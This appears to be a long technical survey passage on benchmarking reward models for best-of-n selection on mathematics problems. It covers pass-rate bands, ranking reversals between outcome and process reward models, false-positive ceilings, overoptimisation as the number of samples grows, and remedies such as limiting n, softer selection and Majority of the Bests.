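A problem's difficulty can mean either how rarely the policy solves it, as measured by the pass rate, or how hard it is to tell the policy's correct solutions from its wrong ones. A policy might solve a long calculation only one time in five because it keeps making slips, but a reward model can catch them by redoing the arithmetic. The same policy might answer a chemistry question correctly four times in five, but a reward model that doesn't know the chemistry could not pick out the wrong answer.

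The levels from 1 to 5 printed with MATH problems measure neither of these. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) sorted the MATH500 problems by printed level and by the pass rate of a small policy, Qwen2.5-3B. Majority vote was right on 37% of the level 5 problems, but on only 5.3% of the problems the policy solved at most once in ten attempts. Level 5 must therefore include many problems that even this policy solves regularly. Some papers mix the two definitions. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), for example, uses printed levels for MATH and a policy's pass rate for physics questions, so "hard" means different things in the same analysis.

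Even well-measured human error rates don't reliably predict which problems a model will get wrong. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) has 339 Korean college-entrance problems with official error rates from hundreds of thousands of examinees. Two models with nearly the same accuracy on them could fail on very different problems, one mostly on those that people found hard and the other on some that people found easy.

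### When a reward model has a choice

If a policy solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, all n attempts are correct with probability p^n and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that they include both kinds is

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n.

A perfect selector picks a correct answer whenever at least one attempt is correct, while the worst possible selector does so only when every attempt is correct. The gap between their accuracies is therefore the share of problems with both correct and incorrect attempts.

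| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed sample, n = 8 | Chance of a mixed sample, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 0.80 or 0.20 | 83% | nearly 100% |
| 0.90 or 0.10 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 34% | 96% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 8% | 47% |

If n solutions are drawn without replacement from a stored pool of K, of which c are correct, the exact probability of drawing both correct and incorrect solutions is 1 − [C(c, n) + C(K − c, n)] / C(K, n).

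Problems that the policy always solves or never solves add the same amount to every reward model's score. Suppose a policy always solves 300 of 500 problems, never solves 50, and produces both correct and incorrect attempts on the other 150. Reward model X selects a correct attempt on 70% of those 150 problems, and Y does so on 60%. X then scores (300 + 105)/500, or 81%, and Y scores 78%. Both scores include 60 points from the 300 easy problems, and the ten-point difference between the models shrinks to three because only 30% of the problems can distinguish them.

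Deleting the other 350 problems would restore the ten-point difference, but the comparison would be barely more certain, because the standard error would grow by almost the same factor. To gain precision, the tester has to replace them with mixed problems.

### AceMath-RewardBench, set by set

The seven problem sets in AceMath-RewardBench differ widely in how well they separate reward models. The table compares the eight reward models that *AceMath* tested in 2024, using best-of-8 accuracy on solutions from eight policies.

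| Problem set | Majority vote (%) | Lowest reward model (%) | Highest reward model (%) | Spread (points) | Pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.22 | 95.10 | 97.23 | 2.13 | 98.86 |
| MATH500 | 83.11 | 74.16 | 86.72 | 12.56 | 91.84 |
| MMLU science and mathematics | 78.21 | 70.60 | 87.01 | 16.41 | 96.15 |
| Chinese entrance exam 2023 | 68.21 | 66.63 | 74.69 | 8.06 | 82.09 |
| College Math | 45.01 | 42.57 | 47.29 | 4.72 | 56.38 |
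| OlympiadBench | 42.69 | 39.07 | 49.23 | 10.16 | 59.00 |
| Minerva Math | 41.20 | 36.25 | 45.06 | 8.81 | 56.18 |

GSM8K hardly separates the reward models, because the policies solve most of its problems so reliably that even the weakest reward model scores 95.10%. The spread in scores on OlympiadBench is almost five times as large, although 41% of the samples there contain no correct solution and so add nothing to any reward model's score.

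Hard sets don't always separate reward models well, though. On College Math, 44% of samples contain no correct solution, and the spread between reward models is less than five points. The spread is widest on MMLU, where the questions are fairly easy for the policies and majority vote is right 78% of the time. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B ranks second of the eight reward models on GSM8K and seventh on MMLU.

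*AceMath* also trained reward models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and tracked their accuracy as the training data grew. On GSM8K, models of every size improved steadily. On Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and MMLU, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters barely improved, while those with 14 and 32 billion gained more. A developer who tested only on GSM8K might therefore collect more data for a small reward model when a larger model was needed. The need for college-level knowledge could explain the result on MMLU, though a low pass rate can't.

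### How the mix of problems can reverse a ranking

Li and colleagues compared an outcome reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, with a process reward model, Skywork-o1-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B. They divided the MATH500 problems into five bands based on how many of ten attempts Qwen2.5-3B got right, then measured best-of-128 accuracy in each band.

| Band | Problems | Majority vote (%) | Outcome reward model (%) | Process reward model (%) |
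|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest (9 or 10 correct) | 163 | 98.8 | 99.4 | 88.3 |
| Second easiest | 83 | 98.8 | 92.8 | 71.1 |
| Middle | 56 | 80.4 | 69.6 | 78.6 |
| Second hardest | 65 | 49.2 | 58.5 | 53.8 |
| Hardest (0 or 1 correct) | 133 | 5.3 | 17.3 | 21.8 |
| All | 500 | 65.4 | 67.8 | 62.2 |

The outcome reward model leads by 5.6 points overall, but only because MATH500 has many problems that this policy finds easy. At the accuracies in the table, if a set drew 80% of its problems from the easiest band and 20% from the hardest, the outcome reward model would score 83.0% and the process reward model 75.0%. If those proportions were reversed, the same models would score 33.7% and 35.1%, and the process reward model would rank first.

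A real set can have a mix like the second one. Of the 200 OlympiadBench problems Li and colleagues used, 130 fell into the hardest band. If both reward models kept their MATH500 accuracy in each band, they would each score 41.4% on the OlympiadBench mix, so the change of mix alone would remove the outcome reward model's lead. In the actual OlympiadBench test, with 32 attempts per problem, the process reward model scored 34.0% and the outcome reward model 31.5%.

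The lead is only five problems on OlympiadBench and six in the hardest band of MATH500, so either lead could be due to chance. The difference in the easiest band is much less likely to be due to chance, because the outcome reward model selected correctly on 162 problems and the process reward model on 144.

Li and colleagues conclude that reward models do worse than majority vote on easy problems and better on hard ones. Part of this pattern arises because they sorted problems by how often the policy answers correctly. Majority vote almost always succeeds when the policy is right nine times in ten and almost always fails when it is right at most once in ten, so a reward model has little room to do better than the vote in the easiest band and little room to do worse in the hardest. Sorting by printed difficulty level avoids most of this effect. At level 1, majority vote scored 93%, the outcome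 reward model 86% and the process reward model 79%. At level 5, the scores were 37%, 38% and 46%. The reward models still do worse on easy problems, but the outcome reward model's advantage on hard ones almost disappears.

Other comparisons also reverse between easier and harder sets. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beat their reward model on GSM8K by 95.4% to 93.3% at n = 128, a lead of about 28 problems. On MATH500, their model won by 79.0% to 70.2%, a lead of 44 problems. Both margins are too large to be explained by luck on a few problems.

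Process reward models don't always gain on outcome reward models as problems get harder. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) found that reasoning models used as judges worked better when scoring whole solutions on difficult problems and steps on easier ones. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B beat the outcome reward model Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B on MATH500 by 87.8% to 82.0%, but lost on AIME 2024 by 23.3% to 36.7%. The AIME gap is four problems out of 30, but it changes which model ranks higher overall. The outcome reward model leads by 60.5% to 59.2% on average across all six test sets, while the process reward model leads by 66.3% to 65.3% if AIME is excluded.

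### Which solutions are hard to judge

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied how a problem's difficulty affects the model that judges solutions to it. They had 15 language models attempt each of 2,347 mathematics problems 64 times, then had every model judge a selection of attempts by all 15. They measured a problem's difficulty by its average pass rate across the models. As problems got harder, the judges accepted a smaller share of the correct solutions, while the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend.

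Judges probably reject more correct solutions on hard problems because they often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. A judge's own answer is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem, and it then rejects a correct solution that disagrees. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, which leaves most of them unexplained.

Wrong solutions were harder to catch when a stronger policy had written them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weak policies often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors, while a strong policy may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from the mistake. So even when two policies have the same pass rate on a problem, one policy's solutions can be much harder for a reward model to judge.

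These results are for yes-or-no verdicts, but best-of-n selection only needs the answers ranked correctly. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) shows how much a model's verdicts and rankings can differ in accuracy. On hard problems, its reward model scored only 65% of correct answers above 0.5, but a randomly chosen correct answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 89% of the time. Correct answers averaged 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, and many correct answers scored below 0.5 but still ranked above wrong ones. The 89% may overstate how well the model selects answers, because the two answers can come from different problems.

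*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a more hopeful but limited result for difficult mathematics. Three leading models judged the steps of their own solutions, and the share of steps they judged correctly was nearly always higher than the share they had written correctly. This shows only that the models did better than a judge that approves every step, since such a judge would agree with the human markers on exactly the steps that were correct.

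Reward models trained on easier problems often judge harder ones badly. Liu and colleagues report that process reward models trained on GSM8K or MATH lose accuracy on AIME-level problems. Li and colleagues list ProcessBench scores for Skywork-o1 that fall from 70.8 on GSM8K to 21.0 on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general language model, falls from 74.9 to 41.0, so its lead over Skywork-o1 grows from about four points to 20.

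However, a less accurate reward model can still be useful. Liu and colleagues cite experiments by Sun and others in which process reward models trained on easy problems outperformed majority vote by 8–10% on harder ones. The experiments used weighted voting, which adds up the reward model's scores for each final answer.

Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as judges that filter out wrong solutions. Neither helped much on the easiest or the hardest problems, and the difference between them was smallest there. Both reliably recognised correct solutions to the easy problems, while even GPT-4o was not accurate enough on the hardest ones. A benchmark made up mostly of very easy or very hard problems could therefore make a weak reward model look as good as a strong one.

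### Reporting scores by pass-rate band

The simplest protection against a reversal is to report accuracy separately for each pass-rate band, along with the number of problems in the band and the policy used to define it. A developer can then weight the bands to match the intended use, as with the OlympiadBench mix above. The weighted accuracy is only an estimate if the developer's policy makes different kinds of errors.

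The tester should estimate pass rates from attempts that are not in the pool, and ten attempts are too few. A problem that the policy solves 20% of the time has a 38% chance of yielding at most one correct solution in ten attempts, which would put it in the hardest band of Li and colleagues. That band is also too wide, because it includes both problems that the policy solves once in ten attempts and problems that it almost never solves. This is partly why the outcome reward model scored 17.3% in the band on MATH500 but only 3.8% on OlympiadBench, though the smaller number of attempts on OlympiadBench probably contributed too.

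*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) divides hard problems more finely. It counts the attempts a policy needs to get its first correct answer, averages the count over three runs, and divides the bands at 1, 8, 32 and 256 attempts. This suits training, where the aim is to find problems the policy can only just solve. A reward-model benchmark needs equally fine bands for easy problems, because a set of sampled answers is as unlikely to include both correct and incorrect ones at a 99% pass rate as at a 1% pass rate.

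A tester can also report accuracy on mixed samples alone, by subtracting the share of samples in which every solution is correct from the best-of-n score, then dividing by the share that is mixed. In the example with 500 problems, X scored 81%, and 60 of those points came from problems with only correct solutions. Mixed problems made up 30% of the set, so X's accuracy on them is (81 − 60)/30, or 70%.

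Mixed samples still differ in difficulty. With n = 8, random selection is right on 85% of mixed samples when the pass rate is 0.95, on 50% when it is 0.5, and on 15% when it is 0.05. A mixed sample from an easy problem usually contains only one wrong solution, which random selection will probably avoid. Scores on mixed samples therefore need the same breakdown by band, or at least the random baseline beside them.

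### The objection to filtering on one policy

If a benchmark keeps only mixed problems, meaning those with both correct and incorrect attempts, its selection depends on the policy that supplied the attempts. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) samples 16 answers to each problem and keeps the problem only if between 1 and 15 are correct, so each base model gets its own training set. That is sensible for training, but in a public benchmark the same filter would keep problems that a stronger policy always solves and discard some that it would solve only sometimes.

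The filter also favours problems on which one policy makes persistent mistakes. A reward model built from the same base model may share those mistakes and score worse than it would on another policy's solutions. The filter can also discard problems that the policy could solve but didn't, as *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) warns.

MathArena Apex is an extreme example of choosing problems because models fail them. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes it as 12 problems from 2025 competitions that the leading models of the time could not solve. Nearly every set of solutions sampled from those models would have contained only wrong ones, so Apex would have been almost useless for comparing reward models. A companion set of 48 problems, which the same models got right about half the time, would have been far more suitable.

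Zhou and colleagues average pass rates over many policies, which makes their definition of difficulty depend less on any one policy. But an average of 50% can mean that every policy solves the problem half the time, or that half the policies always solve it and the rest never do. In the second case, no single policy produces both correct and incorrect solutions.

How much the objection matters depends on who will use the benchmark. A developer choosing a reward model for one policy should keep only the problems that the policy solves in some samples and fails in others, because the choice of reward model makes no difference on the rest. The publisher of a general benchmark should keep all the problems and release each policy's pass rate on each problem, so that users can filter for themselves.

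### Stronger policies and older problem sets

Policies have improved so much that the older sets now contain few problems that they sometimes solve and sometimes get wrong. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, sampled 128 attempts at each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. Their policy, with only 1.5 billion parameters, solved 2,455 of them every time and another 2,147 at least 121 times. So for 61% of the problems, eight attempts would include a wrong one at most about 36% of the time.

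AIME has become too easy for the strongest policies as well. *Riemann-Bench* (2026) reports near-perfect AIME scores for the leading models of early 2026. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that MathArena, an evaluation platform for mathematics, has retired all its competition benchmarks, including Apex, because models had saturated them or might have seen the problems in training.

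MathArena now takes final-answer questions from new research papers every month, and in August 2026 it made them harder by favouring open questions that a paper had just resolved. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 90.4% of the October questions correctly, while DeepSeek V4.1 answered 38.3%. The same set of questions can be nearly saturated for one policy and difficult for another.

A tester can't work out from an average pass rate how many problems will get a mix of right and wrong answers. If GPT-6.1 Sol had a 90.4% chance of solving each October question, 55% of samples of eight answers would be mixed. If it always solved nine tenths of the questions and never solved the rest, no samples would be mixed. The tester has to sample several answers to each question to find out.

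Sampling from a weaker policy would again produce both right and wrong attempts on an old problem set, but many of the errors would be the obvious ones that reward models catch most easily. A tester could instead adapt the training method of Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, who had their policy continue from the start of one of its rare wrong attempts. They chose how much of the attempt to keep so that about half of the continuations reached the right answer. This yields many more errors from the strong policy itself, although all the errors on a problem would then start from the same few mistaken steps.

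## What happens as more solutions are sampled

A larger sample gives the policy more chances to produce a correct solution, so pass@n never falls as n grows. Best-of-n accuracy can level off or fall, because the sample also contains more incorrect solutions, and the best correct one has to outscore all of them. A reward model can fail this harder test and still have high pairwise accuracy, which is an average over ordinary pairs.

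### A reward model that only accepts or rejects

Suppose a reward model gives each solution a 1 for "accept" or a 0 for "reject". It wrongly accepts a share α of the incorrect solutions and wrongly rejects a share β of the correct ones. Best-of-n then picks at random among the accepted solutions. Once n is so large that the sample almost always contains an accepted solution, accuracy settles at the share of accepted solutions that are correct:

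p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α].

The table shows two problems with α and β both equal to 0.1. If the reward model rejects every solution in a sample, it picks one of them at random.

| n | Best-of-n, p = 0.2 | Pass@n, p = 0.2 | Best-of-n, p = 0.02 | Pass@n, p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 8 | 63% | 83% | 10% | 15% |
| 64 | 69% | nearly 100% | 16% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 69% | nearly 100% | 16% | nearly 100% |

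In both cases, the reward model accepts 90% of correct solutions and rejects 90% of incorrect ones. Accepting a solution multiplies the odds that it is correct by (1 − β)/α, which is 9 here. On the easier problem, odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, a probability of 69%, but on the harder one, odds of 1 to 49 become 9 to 49, or 16%. Most accepted solutions to the harder problem are wrong because so many of the sampled solutions were wrong to begin with.

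Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove two special cases of the formula. If the reward model never rejects a correct solution, false positives keep accuracy below p/[p + (1 − p)α]. If it never accepts an incorrect one, accuracy still reaches 100%, and false negatives only slow the rise. They conclude that developers should concentrate on false positives, which is good advice for hard problems. At p = 0.02, halving α raises the ceiling from 16% to 27%, while halving β hardly changes it. But when α is above zero, false negatives also lower the ceiling. At p = 0.2 and α = 0.1, raising β from 0 to 0.5 lowers it from 71% to 56%.

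The false-positive rates of real process reward models can be high. Agrawal and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95% of the correct steps in the PRMBench test, but also 69% of the incorrect ones. They attribute this partly to the training data, since 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct but only 14.2% of the whole solutions are. Retraining the model to compare correct steps with incorrect ones cut the false-positive rate to 47% but raised the false-negative rate from 4% to 13%. These rates apply to single steps, so they can't be used directly in the formula for whole solutions. The retrained model also did better in best-of-n experiments, but those experiments used a vote weighted by the reward model's scores, so they didn't test the ceiling directly.

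The ceiling applies to each problem separately, so the average ceiling can't be calculated from the average α alone. If α is 0 on half of the problems and 0.2 on the other half, with p = 0.2 and β = 0.1 throughout, accuracy settles at 76%, whereas using the average α of 0.1 would give 69%.

If a reward model can only accept or reject a solution, accuracy levels off as more solutions are sampled but doesn't fall, as long as the model accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. A larger sample only makes it more likely that at least one solution is accepted. With more than two possible scores, accuracy can fall, because a larger sample may include an incorrect solution that outscores a correct one already found.

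### The best correct solution against the best incorrect one

Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scored correct solution scores above the highest-scored incorrect one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) bases its analysis on this comparison. If each solution is correct with probability p, a sample of n contains about np correct solutions and n(1 − p) incorrect ones. As n grows, the best score in each group rises, and which group has the higher best score depends on which one's rises faster.

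The first step of the curve depends on pairwise accuracy. Two solutions are both correct with probability p², and one of each kind with probability 2p(1 − p). If a is the pairwise accuracy on this problem, then

V(2) = p² + 2p(1 − p)a,

which is more than p exactly when a is above 50%. At large n, the result depends on the upper tails, meaning the highest-scored few per cent of correct and incorrect solutions. Combining the two conditions gives four patterns:

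| Pairwise accuracy | Side with the stronger upper tail | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Correct | Typically rises throughout |
| Below 50% | Correct | Falls, then recovers |
| Above 50% | Incorrect | Rises, then falls |
| Below 50% | Incorrect | Typically falls throughout |

The third pattern is overoptimisation caused by selection alone, which Yano and colleagues call reward hacking. A benchmark of pairs can't distinguish it from the first pattern, because the reward model's pairwise accuracy is above 50% in both.

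A simple model shows how the third pattern can arise. Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect solutions follow normal distributions, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). The correct side's lead in the mean stays fixed, but any difference in spread counts for more and more as n grows. If incorrect scores have the lower mean and the wider spread, the two maxima meet at about

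n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)].

Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1 for correct solutions and 1.5 for incorrect ones. Then n* is e², or about 7, when the means are 1 apart, and e⁸, or about 2,981, when they are 2 apart.

However, n* only approximates the peak of the curve, as Yano and colleagues point out. It agreed well with the observed peak in their simulations, but it can also be far off. The next table compares n* with accuracies calculated directly from the two distributions, for a problem with a pass rate of 50%.

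| | Means 1 apart | Means 2 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 71% | 87% |
| n* | about 7 | about 2,981 |
| n at which accuracy peaks | 5 | about 24 |
| Accuracy at the peak | 65% | 87% |
| Accuracy at n = 64 | 50% | 86% |
| Accuracy at n = 256 | 35% | 83% |

In the first case, a reward model that ranks 71% of pairs correctly does no better than a random pick at n = 64, and much worse at n = 256. In the second, accuracy peaks at about n = 24, then falls so slowly that a tester might not notice, reaching about 72% by n = 2,981. Accuracy starts to fall as soon as extra samples raise the top score among incorrect solutions more than the top score among correct ones, which can happen long before the two scores are equal.

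The formula is also very sensitive to its inputs. If a tester measured the wider standard deviation as 1.4 instead of 1.5, the second n* would be about 268,000. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why a peak exists than for choosing n.

### How much weight falls on the top scores

Gui and colleagues describe the same problem without assuming any particular distribution. Rank all the solutions a policy might write to a problem by score, and let u be the share that score lower than a given one. Let Q(u) be the chance that a solution at that rank is correct. Then

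V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n u^(n − 1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

For a solution at rank u to win, the other n − 1 must all rank below it, which has probability u^(n − 1). The factor n is there because any of the n solutions could be the winner. Best-of-n accuracy is therefore a weighted average of Q that gives more weight to the top ranks as n grows.

| n | Weight on the top 10% of scores | Weight on the top 1% |
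|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 8 | 57% | 8% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 92% |

At n = 64, the selected solution comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. Suppose a policy's pass rate is 50%, and 90% of the solutions in that top 1% are correct. If all of the solutions in the top 1% were incorrect instead, pairwise accuracy would drop by only about 2 points, but best-of-64 accuracy would drop by about 43 points. A tester who measured only pairwise accuracy would probably attribute the change to noise.

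An extra solution can change the result only if it outscores the best one so far, so the effect of going from n to n + 1 depends mostly on how Q changes near rank n/(n + 1). This is the 89th percentile for the ninth solution and the 98th for the 65th. Gui and colleagues also prove that V(n) can't have more turning points than Q. If Q never falls, more samples never hurt. If Q rises to one peak and then falls, V(n) has at most one peak, so a developer can stop at the first n where the true gain is zero or negative. Q may have several peaks when averaged over many problems, even if it has only one on each, for instance when easy problems peak early and hard ones late.

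Whether Q falls at the top depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes. Gui and colleagues first treat a score as true quality plus an independent random error:

- With normally distributed errors, a very high score is strong evidence of quality, and accuracy keeps rising.
- With errors whose tails shrink exponentially, extremely high scores stop adding evidence, and accuracy levels off as it does for the accept-or-reject model.
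- With heavier tails, in which huge errors are more common, the highest scores come mainly from luck, and accuracy eventually returns to the pass rate.

When the size of the reward model's error depends on a solution's quality, even normally distributed errors can make the true quality of the selected solution fall as more are sampled, as in the example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5. If the worst solutions have the most variable scores, picking the highest-scoring solution can end up worse than picking one at random. In one simulation of this kind, the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet true quality peaked at n = 32 and then fell.

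Better average ranking helps, but it doesn't necessarily prevent the fall. In a simulation with heavy-tailed errors, Gui and colleagues raised the correlation between score and true quality from 0.5 to 0.95. The peak moved from n = 12 to n = 32, and the later fall shrank by about 40%.

### Evidence from mathematics

To test real reward models, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 solutions to every problem in MATH500 and the GSM8K test set. Three Skywork-Reward-V2 models and the Tulu-3 8B reward model scored the same solutions. The researchers counted a fall in accuracy from its peak to n = 256 as real only if the 95% interval for the fall, adjusted for the choice of peak, was entirely above zero.

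With the question shown, none of the eight curves had such a fall. The largest apparent drop was 0.7 points. But on GSM8K all four curves peaked between n = 12 and n = 24, so sampling another 230 or so solutions did not improve accuracy. On MATH500, only the largest Skywork model had its highest accuracy at n = 256.

Best-of-n accuracy clearly fell in one case, when Tulu-3 8B scored MATH500 solutions without seeing the questions. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6.0 points lower at n = 256 (interval 3.2 to 8.8 points). The 1% of solutions that the model scored highest were correct 3.1 points less often than the average solution. When it saw the questions, its top 1% were correct 5.4 points more often than average.

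The fall may come mainly from a change in format rather than from the missing question. In this condition the researchers also presented the solution as a user's message. When they restored the usual format and replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", the peak moved to n = 96 and the fall was no longer distinguishable from zero. A developer who gives a reward model solutions in the wrong chat format might therefore cause a fall that wouldn't occur in normal use.

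Labelling errors may also account for part of this fall. The checker looked for a boxed answer and required an exact match. In the failing condition, the top-scored solutions were 2.6 percentage points less likely than the others to contain a box. Some of them may have had the right answer in a form the checker couldn't parse.

Gui and colleagues also examined 65 combinations of 13 reward models and the five tasks in PPE. For each prompt, they compared the four highest-scored responses with the full set of 32. The top four were correct less often than the average response in six combinations, all on the Python programming tasks of MBPP+ and none in mathematics. Accuracy clearly rose and then fell in only one of the six, Eurus-RM-7B, where it peaked at n = 2 and dropped 5.9 points by n = 32. In four others, a single attempt was more accurate than selecting from any larger number of responses.

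On the programming tasks, these six reward models ranked only 39% to 54% of pairs correctly. An ordinary pairwise test would have revealed their weakness, so they are not good examples of high average accuracy hiding a bad upper tail. The researchers split the prompts for each combination into two halves and used one half to predict whether a limit on n would help on the other. Given one case where a limit clearly helped and one where it didn't, the upper-tail measure ranked them correctly 98.3% of the time, compared with 97.2% for pairwise accuracy. The difference is within the noise, partly because a limit clearly helped in only nine of 130 tests.

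The results also depend on which policy wrote the responses. On the programming tasks, the four responses that Eurus-RM-7B ranked highest beat the average by 13.0 points when Llama 3 8B had written them, but fell 12.7 points below it when Claude 3 Haiku had. A curve from responses pooled across policies may therefore not hold for any one of them.

### Evidence from larger samples

These experiments stop at 256 solutions in one case and 32 in the other. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 solutions per problem with six reward models, on MATH, GSM8K, formal proofs and competitive programming. Some of their curves for MATH and GSM8K turn down.

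Across all the tasks, accuracy with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192. On the cases the researchers classed as reward hacking, it fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. They presumably chose those cases because accuracy fell as n increased, so the drop is expected. Still, it shows that average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some problems falls sharply.

Yano and colleagues argue that such cases may be frequent, because in 71% of the instances they examined, incorrect solutions had a lower mean score and a wider spread than correct ones. If the scores were normally distributed, accuracy in all of those instances would eventually fall to zero. Yet average accuracy was still rising at n = 8,192 with every reward model in their detailed results.

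One likely reason is that much of the extra spread in the incorrect solutions' scores is at the low end. For GSM8K solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the Qwen3-8B reward model's scores had a mean of 6.4 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for correct solutions, and a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2.7 for incorrect ones. The formula for n* gives about 125. But the incorrect scores had a long tail of low values, which best-of-n never picks. A standard deviation doesn't show which end of the distribution is wide, so a tester should look at the top scores directly.

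Cobbe and colleagues had already reported falling accuracy in 2021. On GSM8K, accuracy rose until they sampled about 400 solutions per problem and then declined. They suggested that a large enough search finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The GSM8K curves of Gui and colleagues don't contradict this, because they end at n = 256. The two studies also used very different policies and reward models.

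*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard reference for the general effect. It is weaker evidence about mathematics because its experiments used general instructions and judged responses by a larger reward model's score rather than by checking them against reference answers.

The results suggest that large falls in average accuracy are uncommon when recent reward models are given the correct input format and tested on standard mathematics sets with up to a few hundred samples per problem. Accuracy levels off much more often. Falls on individual problems are harder to rule out because most papers report only averages.

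### Limits on n and softer selection

The simplest remedy is to limit n. Gui and colleagues used half of the prompts to decide whether to limit n for each combination, and at what value, then measured the effect on the other half. In the six combinations with a bad upper tail, the limit raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points over best-of-32. For four of the six, the best n on the full data was 1, so it was better not to use the reward model for that task. The average gain over all 65 combinations was 0.9 points.

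Softer selection keeps all n solutions but doesn't always pick the top one. Gui and colleagues tested a version that picks each solution with probability proportional to exp(λu), where u is the solution's rank within the sample, scaled from 0 to 1. With λ = 0 the pick is random, and with a very large λ the method is ordinary best-of-n. They chose λ using labelled prompts, and the method did about as well as limiting n, gaining 9.2 points on the six bad combinations and 0.7 overall. When the two are equally accurate, limiting n is preferable because it requires generating fewer solutions.

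Both methods need labelled solutions, but Yano and colleagues propose a way to limit n without them. They fit two normal distributions to the scores of the solutions sampled so far and assume that the one with the higher mean contains the correct solutions. If the distribution with the lower mean is wider, they stop sampling once n reaches the estimated n*, but never before sampling 32 solutions.

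For now, the rule mainly saves computation. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and a budget of 8,192, it saved 28% of the samples and left overall accuracy almost unchanged, at 39.4% instead of 39.5%. On the reward-hacking cases, it raised accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%, but best-of-32 had reached 15.7% on the same cases. The rule often stopped too late or not at all, as one would expect if n* tends to lie beyond the peak.

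### Majority of the Bests

Voting can also reduce the influence of a single high score. Best-of-n might return a different answer to the same problem if another n solutions were sampled. In *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) found that best-of-64 had between a 10% and a 90% chance of success on about 175 of 500 mathematics problems. In such cases the correct answer is often still the one best-of-64 is most likely to return, so they estimate which answer is most likely and choose it.

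The method draws many small groups of m solutions, with replacement, from the n available. It selects the highest-scored solution in each group, then holds a vote among the selected solutions' final answers. Suppose there are nine solutions to the cable problem, whose correct answer is 34 dollars, and m is 3. The solution in position j, counted from the lowest score, is selected from a fraction (j/9)³ − ((j − 1)/9)³ of the groups.

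| Position by score | Final answer | Share of groups won |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 42 (wrong) | 29.8% |
| Second | 34 (right) | 23.2% |
| Third | 34 (right) | 17.4% |
| Fourth | 28 (wrong) | 12.5% |
| Fifth | 36 (wrong) | 8.4% |
| Sixth to ninth | 30 (wrong) | 8.8% in total |

Best-of-9 returns 42, and a plain majority vote returns 30. Majority of the Bests returns 34, which wins 40.6% of the groups.

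The group size m has to be well below n. If m equals n, the top-scoring solution appears in about 63% of the groups and wins all of them, so the method just returns the best-of-n answer. Rakhsha and colleagues found that setting m to the square root of n works nearly as well as the best choice. For n = 128, m is about 11, and the top-scoring solution wins only about 8% of the groups, so one unusually high score can't decide the result on its own.

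They compared the methods on MATH500 with three policies and two reward models from 2024, ArmoRM and GRM. The table shows accuracies at n = 128, with standard errors of about 1.1 points. The last column uses their automatic choice of m.

| Policy and reward model | Best-of-n (%) | Majority vote (%) | Vote weighted by score (%) | Majority of the Bests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ArmoRM | 51.55 | 60.65 | 62.90 | 62.90 |
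| Llama 3.1 8B, GRM | 56.65 | 60.65 | 63.55 | 64.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ArmoRM | 52.20 | 52.90 | 53.85 | 56.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 54.95 | 52.90 | 56.15 | 57.45 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, ArmoRM | 60.60 | 66.40 | 67.10 | 68.50 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GRM | 63.95 | 66.40 | 67.45 | 69.95 |

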